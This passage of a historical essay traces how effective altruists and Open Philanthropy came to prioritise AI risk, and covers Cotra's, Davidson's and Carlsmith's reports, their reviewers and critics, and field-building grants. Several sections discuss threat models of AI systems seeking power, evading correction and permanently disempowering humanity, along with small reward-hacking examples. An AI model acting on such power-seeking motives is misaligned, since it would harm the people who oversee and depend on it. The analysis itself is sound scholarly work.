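Karnofsky's priorities certainly changed between 2012 and 2016, and Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015. It is less clear that the wider effective altruist movement changed in the same way.

The EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire for people in the movement, is the best record of what members thought. Global poverty was the most popular cause in 2014, 2015 and 2017. In 2017, 41 per cent of respondents called it a top priority, against 16 per cent for AI. In 2019 poverty was still the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to choose between a few broad categories, more chose the long-term future than poverty. In the later surveys, the most engaged members rated AI more highly than newcomers did.

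So members' views moved towards AI, but more slowly than leaders' views did. The surveys can't show how many individuals changed their minds, because different people answered each year. If new members arrive already worried about AI and others leave, the average changes without anyone being persuaded.

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, disputes that effective altruism turned towards AI. In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023), she argues that existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, was central to the movement from the start. By her account, the movement emphasised global poverty to the public and new recruits, while its core members pursued an agenda taken from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. She describes this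 agenda as "hidden in plain sight" because members discussed it openly in places that outsiders seldom read.

Much evidence supports her account. Ord was working at FHI while he helped found the movement, the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with FHI in Oxford, and many early members came from LessWrong. Beckstead finished a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future in 2013, before he joined Open Philanthropy. Her account also predicts the survey's gap between newcomers and engaged members, but the gap would be just as likely if people joined out of concern about poverty and were persuaded by the arguments about AI over several years. Surveys that followed the same people from their first year in the movement could help separate the two explanations.

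Her argument fits the Oxford philosophers and the rationalists much better than it fits the funders. GiveWell began in 2007 with no connection to MIRI's agenda, and Karnofsky would have been unlikely to publish a long attack on MIRI in 2012 if he had secretly shared that agenda. Her account also fits poorly with the whole field's spending, which was only $1.75 million in 2014.

A movement can also start newcomers on its least controversial topic without meaning to deceive them, as most political parties and churches do. The practice becomes misleading if people give time or money for one purpose and leaders use it for another. Donors to GiveWell's top charities did not face this problem, because their money went to the charities they had chosen. Students who joined a local group to fight poverty and found that its organisers mostly wanted recruits for AI safety had more reason to complain.

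Gleiberman's history is most useful for judging how independently Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger of AI. Some of the movement's founders had taken that danger seriously for years before he did, so their agreement with him in 2016 was not new evidence for the cause.

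## The detailed reports that came after the commitment, and their critics

By 2018 Open Philanthropy had committed large sums to AI and planned to spend far more. That year Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, told an effective altruism conference in London that too little work had gone into the case for prioritising AI. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that the argument for catastrophic accidents still came mostly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Most of this writing predated the rise of deep learning.

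He doubted that the argument fitted the new methods. In the usual story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else, and its makers then give it a goal. In machine learning, developers supply feedback from the start, and the system becomes more capable as it learns. Programs had also learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify precisely, so he did not see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn. He also did not accept that a technology's importance means early donors can steer it. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to turn out well for people today might have found nothing useful to do.

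Hardly anyone was criticising the argument in detail. One response, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, states, "We have no good critics", and attributes this to sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thinking the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth their time. Garfinkel suggested that the movement watch for "justification drift", in which people's interest in AI stays the same while their reasons for it keep changing.

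In 2020 Garfinkel repeated the complaint in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, whose summary says the classic arguments had received "insufficient scrutiny given this level of investment". In the online discussion that followed, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he was not sure what. He noted that effective altruists had recently become less convinced that AI would advance in a sudden leap, but that many of the arguments that changed their minds could have been made ten years earlier. He suspected that people had deferred too much to others. Wei Dai, whose comparison with cryptography Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, objected that people on LessWrong had noticed many of the problems long before. Another participant remembered staff at leading organisations saying in 2017 that they had moved on from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's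 picture. If so, some of the people closest to the funders had changed their reasons well before they published new ones.

Garfinkel still wanted more people to work on AI safety. In 2018 he guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on technical safety or governance with the very long term in mind, and he knew of no other cause with a much stronger case.

### Cotra's forecast from the brain

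In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy finished a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of the time, and when someone could afford it. According to Open Philanthropy, she considered how better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets would bring that date closer.

She took her estimates of the computation from biology, which is why people call the method "biological anchors". Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone who reaches the age of about 30 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so the brain has by then performed

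10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

This was her lowest anchor. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. She gave most weight to anchors in between, for which she used machine learning results to estimate how much training a neural network about as powerful as the brain would need. Combining the anchors, she forecast a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

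A gap of 17 powers of ten matters less than it seems to, because Cotra assumed exponential growth. In her forecast, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the amount needed about as often, and budgets double every two years until they reach a ceiling. Together these trends give 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so each power of ten takes about two and a half years. If she had overestimated the requirement a thousandfold, her date would be only about eight years too late.

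Yudkowsky attacked the method at the end of 2021, arguing that engineers do not have to build intelligence the way evolution did, so they cannot estimate how much computation they will need from the amount evolution used. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had used a similar method in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky's objection is strong if the anchors are treated as a prediction, but weaker if they are treated as rough upper limits, because evolution did produce intelligence, even with a wasteful search.

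In 2022, only two years after her original forecast, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at about 35 per cent. This was a large revision in the direction that Yudkowsky had urged.

### Davidson on growth and speed

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 whether AI could make the world economy grow much faster. The richest countries have grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900. He found it plausible that growth would be ten times as fast by 2100 if AI could replace people in most jobs.

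Davidson drew on a standard theory in which new ideas drive growth. For most of history, more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more food, so growth sped up. The loop broke when families in richer societies began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people. AI might restore the loop, since a company can spend its profits on more computers and run more artificial researchers on them.

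The main obstacle to faster growth is the work AI cannot do. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of an economy's tasks instantly, but people still have to do the other 10 per cent at their old speed, and every product needs all the tasks. Output can then rise at most tenfold (1 / 0.1). Davidson sent his draft to economists and published their reviews with it, including his arguments with the sceptical reviewers.

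In 2023 Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to perform all of them. His median was about three years. The length of this period affects the danger, because governments and companies would have a much better chance of correcting AI's mistakes if they had 20 years to observe them instead of three. Davidson also partly answered Garfinkel by modelling rapid change without assuming that a single system would leap ahead of the rest.

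### Carlsmith's six premises

Unlike Cotra and Davidson, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of disaster, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project but presented the conclusions as his own, not his employer's. Open Philanthropy had by then been treating AI as a major priority for five years.

The full version, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or persuasion), make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they would gain by holding power over people. Carlsmith divided the argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

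| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
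| Such power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded his estimate to 5 per cent. The 2015 cause report contained no such calculation. A reader who disagrees with him can now say which premise they reject and work out how much it changes the estimate.

The result is very sensitive. If the third and fifth premises each have a 60 per cent chance instead of 40, the total is

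0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 11.6 per cent.

If each has a 20 per cent chance, the total is 1.3 per cent, and if each has a 60 per cent chance, the total is nine times as high. Few people could defend 40 per cent on either question against somebody who preferred 20 or 60. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, without saying in the report which premises had changed.

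He was optimistic mostly because he thought people could notice trouble. He expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and he thought companies would have good commercial reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his estimate). Competition worried him most, since the least careful developer could start using a dangerous system and put pressure on the others to follow.

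### Reviewers without a journal

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, which he had not first submitted to a journal. Carlsmith posted a dozen of them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), some with his replies. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in the same way. Under the instructions in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith would see the answers by default, but reviewers could pass on other comments privately. Unlike at a journal, no editor could respond to the reviews by refusing to publish the report.

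The reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent, given by David Thorstad, a philosopher then working on longtermism at Oxford, to more than 77 per cent, given by Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Garfinkel gave 0.4 per cent. The median was about 3 per cent, but a few very high estimates raised the mean to about 17 per cent. The mean matters more to a funder that maximises expected value and trusts all the reviewers equally, so Soares and two or three others would largely determine the answer.

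The reviewers included philosophers, forecasters and people who worked on AI safety, but Carlsmith described only one as an academic computer scientist. That reviewer put the risk below 0.001 per cent. Open Philanthropy had spent 2016 looking for sceptical machine learning researchers, and the reviews were an obvious opportunity to get their objections in writing.

A second round in 2023 drew on people further outside the movement. The FTX Future Fund started it, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, to read the report and estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith (2023) reported their combined answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares them with his own estimates,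 Thorstad's, and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and one of the most worried reviewers.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible | 77% | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions much harder | 75% | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 90% | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Humanity disempowered | 95% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
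| Existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 44% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 65% | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They expected the technology to arrive and to be hard to make safe, but they thought people would stop it before it did irreparable damage. If Carlsmith had adopted only their figures for the fourth and fifth premises, his estimate would have fallen from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. The disagreement is therefore less about the technology than about how companies and governments behave after something goes badly wrong, and historians of industrial accidents might have known more about that than either Carlsmith or the superforecasters.

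Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view, because he found little in their written arguments to change his mind, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on distant questions, and already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. Open Philanthropy had broken this rule over the open letter in 2015. His reply is consistent, since a result he expected should not change his view much. But it is unclear what a sceptical panel could have told him that would have made a big difference.

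Longer arguments did not end the disagreement either. In a 2022 tournament on risks of all kinds, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together eleven sceptics about AI risk and a group worried about it, whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had recommended. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1 per cent.

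### Long chains and selected believers

Soares thought the report clear and well reasoned but called its 5 per cent estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He objected that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises to an argument lowers its total probability. If every premise is true but a cautious reader gives each 90 per cent, six premises come to 53 per cent and ten to 35. Soares also thought Carlsmith had the argument's structure backwards, because humanity has to get many things right to survive and can fail at any of them.

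The table partly supports the first complaint. Both Kokotajlo and the superforecasters gave higher overall estimates than their own premises imply, though multiplying a group's medians need not give the group's median answer. Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and reworked the argument with three premises (65, 35 and 20 per cent). He again got about 5 per cent, although he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also pointed out that forecasting a disaster in one step can hide how many things have to happen first.

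Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had worked closely with effective altruists, distrusted the chain for nearly the opposite reason. In a January 2023 essay, he argued that many steps in the case for AI risk use fuzzy concepts, such as "goals" or "general intelligence", and that chains of such steps often fail when someone applies them to a real machine. One premise may be true if "agent" means a program that makes plans, while the next is true only if "agent" means something that wants to survive. Multiplying probabilities does not catch this mistake, because a reader can give both premises a high number without noticing that the word has changed meaning. If each of six steps has a 10 per cent chance of such a slip, the argument has only a 53 per cent chance of avoiding one.

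Soares and Sempere may both be right. The multiplication can lower an estimate and vague wording can raise it, but nobody can say by how much, so the 5 per cent figure is best read as Carlsmith's opinion.

Sempere's second doubt was that far more people have spent their working lives improving the case for AI risk than the case against it, so a newcomer meets polished arguments on one side and hasty ones on the other. Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument and 100 find it convincing. If 50 of those 100 go on to study the subject, along with nine of the 900 who were unconvinced, about 85 per cent of the specialists (50 out of 59) will believe in the danger, although 90 per cent of the original audience did not.

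Carlsmith had said much the same about himself. The people he talked to most about AI were "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and so was he, having chosen to work on the subject at Open Philanthropy. He tried to allow for this in his numbers but found it difficult. Climate scientists and epidemiologists are also self-selected, but they can check their beliefs against measurements, which was not possible for a catastrophe expected decades later.

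### Thorstad on the motive for seizing power

Thorstad went on to write the most sustained criticism of the report. He had moved to Vanderbilt University by the time he published his main objection, which concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal and that advanced AI will therefore seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

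- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first is easy to accept, but the argument for catastrophe needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might likewise not pursue one of them at everyone else's expense.

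Thorstad similarly distinguishes harmless misalignment from the dangerous kind. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much to something else that it outweighed the loss. The best-known laboratory failures are nothing like this. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. These were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks systems with a broad education are much less likely to make such errors. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster, as in an example of Russell's. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

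That exchange counters the fear that a machine will take an instruction too literally. It is weak evidence about motives, because a system that understood people but cared nothing for them would give the same reply. Carlsmith's report gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will not make it try to win, even once it understands what people mean by "good". Better evidence of motives comes from how systems behave when they have real opportunities and believe nobody is checking.

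Carlsmith also does not need Thorstad's third claim, that a wide range of agents would seek total power. He needs only some systems in use to do so and nobody to stop them. Similarly, banks need vaults even though most people never rob them. But bank robbers do not take over the world, because everyone else resists them. Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to this resistance, since well-behaved AI systems could help people restrain the others.

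Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is that an agent usually does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its preferences among the four are random, it will have to stay on to get its favourite in three cases out of four. Thorstad's working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such theorems. One difficulty is clear even in this small example, since companies do not choose a system's preferences at random, and preferring to stay on is very different from wanting to rule the world.

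These are good reasons to think the case for catastrophe is incomplete, but they do not justify the numbers Thorstad gave in his review. His estimate was about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Most of the gap comes from two premises, the difficulty of building safe systems, which Thorstad put at 0.1 per cent and Carlsmith at 40, and permanent disempowerment, which Thorstad put at 0.5 per cent and Carlsmith at 40. Showing that nobody has established a premise does not show that it has only a one in a thousand chance of being true.

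Defenders of the cause sometimes reply that a small probability is enough. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, discusses the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's version of this argument, in which a model that deserves only 1 per cent credence can still establish high stakes if it predicts something enormous. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". Chappell's arithmetic is sound, but somebody still has to show that the model deserves 1 per cent credence rather than 0.001 per cent, and Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree about that.

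### Thorstad on runaway self-improvement

Thorstad also criticised the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than people. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he chose it because philosophers he respected, Bostrom and David Chalmers, had defended it in serious work. He did not want to spend time answering posts on internet forums, where much of the case for AI risk had appeared.

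The main dispute is whether, as AI systems improve, research speeds up faster than further progress gets harder. Suppose each doubling of a system's ability makes research s times as fast, but the next doubling takes k times as much research. Each doubling then takes k/s times as long as the one before. If the first takes two months and k/s is one half, the next takes one month, the one after that half a month, and so on, so the infinite series of doublings is over in four months. If k/s is more than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion.

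Thorstad argued in a paper for *Philosophical Studies* that k is large because good ideas get harder to find. By one well-known estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But that increase was spread over roughly 20 doublings, so each needed only about 16 per cent more researchers than the one before (18^(1/20) ≈ 1.16). If doubling computing power had made research even 1.2 times as fast, an automated chip industry would have accelerated.

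His other objections, which concern s, are therefore more important. Exponential growth in hardware has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess, so doubling the hardware may not come close to doubling a system's ability to do research. Work also has bottlenecks, such as factories and experiments that take a fixed time. These objections are serious, but settling them requires measurement, and the answer may differ between writing better software and building chip factories.

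According to Thorstad, the most common reply is that nobody meant such a strong claim. People instead offer a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which AI merely grows until it matches humans. He considers this a retreat, and he is right that the standard definition included accelerating growth. A smaller number, including the research group Epoch AI and some Open Philanthropy staff, have answered with their own models.

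Carlsmith's estimate does not depend on who wins this argument. He wrote that he was putting less emphasis than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement and on one system dominating the world. Systems that improved at an ordinary pace could still seek power if enough people used them carelessly.

### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its views. It first published its own estimates, which were a 20 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, a 60 per cent chance by 2100, and a 15 per cent chance that such AI, once developed, would lead to catastrophe through loss of control. A contestant who persuaded the fund to move the last figure below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent could win the top prize. The contest was unusually well designed, because the fund stated in advance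 what it believed and how far its views would have to move. The fund collapsed before the deadline and awarded nothing. The contest's most useful result was probably the superforecasters' review.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes, on how soon such AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Most of the six winning essays argued that the technology would come later, or pose less danger, than the movement feared. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who based their argument on interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Long-term rates were low, which suggested that investors expected neither outcome within 30 years. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, who rejected the analogy between human evolution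 and a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

The judges stressed that they did not endorse everything in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. That is a sensible way to judge essays, but because they were judged on quality rather than persuasion, unlike in the Future Fund's contest, outsiders cannot tell whether the contest changed any estimates.

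Open Philanthropy announced no change in its AI funding as a result. Jacob Haimes, who interviewed Thorstad for Into AI Safety, counted about $136 million in AI safety grants for 2024, including money for training new researchers that narrower totals leave out. Even allowing for the broader definition, spending appears to have grown well beyond 2023's $46 million. ChatGPT's success and the recovery in the funder's assets would explain the increase better than anything in the essays.

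### Rationalisation or growing care

Thorstad thinks arguments about existential risk have diverted hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more from charities that can save a life for about $5,000. A harsher critic could add that Open Philanthropy made its choice in 2016 and then paid its own staff to justify it. The dates are consistent with that charge, since the grants to OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, totalling $85 million, came before any of these reports. Cotra's forecast was also close to the one Karnofsky had already published, reaching a 10 per cent probability by 2031 rather than 2036.

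Garfinkel feared that the reasons for prioritising AI safety were drifting, and they did change a good deal. The 2015 cause report relied on Bostrom, Karnofsky's forecast on a private list of research problems, Cotra's forecast on comparisons with the brain, and Carlsmith's report on the motives of planning machines. Carlsmith denies that this was drift, at least for himself and others he knows. In his view, the basic worry was always that powerful agents with bad objectives would have reason to disempower people, and assumptions such as a sudden leap in AI capability were never essential to it. He has a point, since dropping the weakest premises improves an argument. But a funder that keeps the same conclusion through four different arguments should ask whether any of them is its actual reason for believing it.

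Other evidence points away from rationalisation. Open Philanthropy published a review that put the risk at one in five million, paid superforecasters whose estimate was a fifth of its own analyst's, and gave prizes to its critics. A funder that only wanted to justify its earlier decisions would be unlikely to do these things. It is also normal to investigate more as the stake grows. An investor may put a little money into a company after two meetings, but have accountants examine it before buying it. In 2020, most of Open Philanthropy's AI grants were still to come, as was nearly all the money it expected to give to longtermist causes. There was also hardly anyone available to write the reports in 2015.

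The comparison with investors fails in one respect, because their accountants can stop the purchase. Open Philanthropy never said which result would have led it to spend less on AI, and it is hard to think of a likely one. The most sceptical answer that any large panel gave on the report was the superforecasters' 1 per cent, which was also the minimum Berger had guessed for his leading risks in 2014. The reports were therefore very unlikely to show that AI safety should not be funded at all.

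The reports could still have guided how much to spend. If the benefit of safety funding grows with the logarithm of the budget, as is commonly assumed, each doubling does about as much good as the last, and the best budget is proportional to the risk. A funder that puts the risk at 10 per cent should then spend ten times as much as one that puts it at 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy published no such rule. Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate in 2022, and the superforecasters' much lower estimate was published a year later, but Open Philanthropy announced no budget change in response to either. Having no institutional view protects staff who disagree, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing which of these estimates, if any, its grants depended on.

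Garfinkel wrote in 2020 that AI safety had been so neglected in 2017 that the movement might have given it about the right amount of money and attention despite mistakes in its reasoning. He added that people should be nervous if that was how they had reached the right decisions.

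## Whether the grants built an academic field or a separate one

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their main reports on AI risk outside academic journals, but from 2015 they also paid professors and doctoral students to work on safety, hoping the subject would become a normal part of computer science. Meanwhile, they and other funders supported forums, training programmes and prizes that let people make a career in AI safety outside universities. Professors had interests of their own, however, and might take the money without changing their research. The other approach drew people who already feared the risk and would happily work on nothing else, but outsiders had less reason to trust their results.

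### The 2015 competition

GiveWell described the Future of Life Institute's research competition as the first set of grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Musk's gift was to cover about $6 million of the cost, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund all the proposals its review panel thought strongest. The institute needed the extra money partly because it had to spend Musk's gift in three equal yearly instalments, so it could not use all of it if any winner needed only one or two years of funding.

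The 37 winning projects covered much more than loss of control of AI. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon won a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, Heather Roff studied human control of weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI. Dietterich, who had doubted in 2014 that machines would improve themselves explosively, won a grant for systems that detect and explain anomalies. The competition could therefore attract researchers who did not share the funders' main worry. MIRI also won a grant.

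The institute capped overheads, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15 per cent, and told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. These terms put off some applicants from leading institutions, who withdrew strong proposals between rounds. GiveWell thought the small budgets might partly explain why the winning projects included little work on deep learning, the technology Karnofsky's forecast would soon depend on.

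Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that, a year and a half into the projects, the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that winners had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy's staff had not examined the projects in depth and gave their opinions of them with low confidence. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, but it would probably not have funded the six policy projects. Eight grants had gone to effective altruists or their organisations, which would probably have done similar work anyway, and two to a rationality training centre and its summer programme.

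Open Philanthropy thought its money had made a fairly small difference, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Six of those eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei, who sat on the review panel, also argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four won. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, believed the involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

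The review's most important lesson concerned academics' motives, as staff had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway. For example, someone who already studies errors in image recognition can add a paragraph about safety to an application and change nothing else. The resulting papers may be good, and they still count towards a total like 43, even though the grant hasn't changed what the researcher works on.

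### Russell's centre at Berkeley

One way to avoid this problem was to give more money to a professor whose motives were not in doubt. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016) knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about. Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined as investigators or collaborators. The centre planned to study, among other topics, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, so that nobody has to write the objective down.

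Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it spread over ten years, and would not have announced a centre without a large new grant. Open Philanthropy's research on how fields grow also suggested that successful philanthropists very often paid for academic centres. Open Philanthropy hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and would establish the subject within machine learning.

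When the grant was made, staff recorded a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation in the field reasonably good. Recording the forecast was good practice, and the spending target was demanding because the grant provided only $1.1 million a year, but the test of reputation was weak. If the aim was to win over mainstream computer scientists, Open Philanthropy should have asked some of them instead of relying on one of its own advisers.

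The centre went on to publish papers and train researchers, as academic centres normally do. CHAI (2022) reported nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and about 30 other graduate and postdoctoral researchers. Two alumni became assistant professors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Karthika Mohan at Oregon State (CHAI, 2021). Between May 2022 and April 2023, the centre's student researchers published 32 papers. Four students finished doctorates in that period and went to DeepMind, a Berkeley AI laboratory, Carnegie Mellon and the new safety research company FAR.ai, according to CHAI's *Progress Report*.

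Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over another five years, more than twice the first grant (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021)). Of the early grants, those to the center came closest to building an academic field in the ordinary sense. Other universities hired Hadfield-Menell and Mohan through their usual procedures, which Open Philanthropy did not control, and both can now train students of their own.

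### Fellowships and public money

Open Philanthropy also tried to reach researchers earlier in their careers. In 2018 it chose its first class of AI fellows, seven doctoral students from more than 180 applicants, and gave them about $1,135,000 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). It planned regular gatherings to help them form a community, and told them to decide for themselves which research was most valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) names eight more fellows, at a cost of about $2.3 million. The next class cost about the same and had ten fellows, chosen from more than 380 applicants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020).

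In 2021 there were 397 applicants. Open Philanthropy reports four winners that year, and Good Ventures reports five. Open Philanthropy chose another 11 in 2022, for about $1.8 million. That brought the five-year total to about 40 students and a little under $9 million, or roughly $215,000 each. The Future of Life Institute started a similar programme in 2021 for students who plan to work on what it calls "AI existential safety" (Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*).

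Open Philanthropy selected its fellows partly for their interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. This was a sensible way to avoid funding existing work under a new label. But it also means that the fellows' concern about AI is not evidence that studying the subject makes people concerned. To get such evidence, a funder could have funded some able students who were undecided or sceptical, then asked for their views again a few years later.

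Public science agencies offered a more independent test because they use panels of outside researchers. After the 2015 open letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Russell, who persuaded the agency to add language like the institute's to a call for research on systems that monitor themselves. Staff at Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell had more influence on public funders than the staff had thought. The NSF later went much further, contributing three dollars for every dollar from Open Philanthropy to a joint AI safety programme. The programme began only in 2023, so most of its research falls after the period covered here, but the agency's willingness to pay was a sign that safety had gained academic standing.

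### Forums, forecasts and prizes

A larger community was growing outside the universities. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They argue that this community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

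They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. The group leads her to the forums, where she finds a job building language models, and she spends her evenings reading safety papers there. Eventually she notices that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what industry and governments think about AI. Each step is harmless, but she met the argument, the advice, the job and the reading list through one set of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than she might think.

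Ahmed presented the work in progress at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, which lists four collaborators. They used qualitative methods to examine what the community wrote and did at each of the four sites, and how these practices hold it together. They deliberately did not study rival communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers, and they call their study an initial landscape. It can therefore show that AI safety has its own institutions and habits, but not that it is more closed than other young fields. Epidemiologists also learn from one another and recruit their own students, so explaining how a belief spreads doesn't show that it is false.

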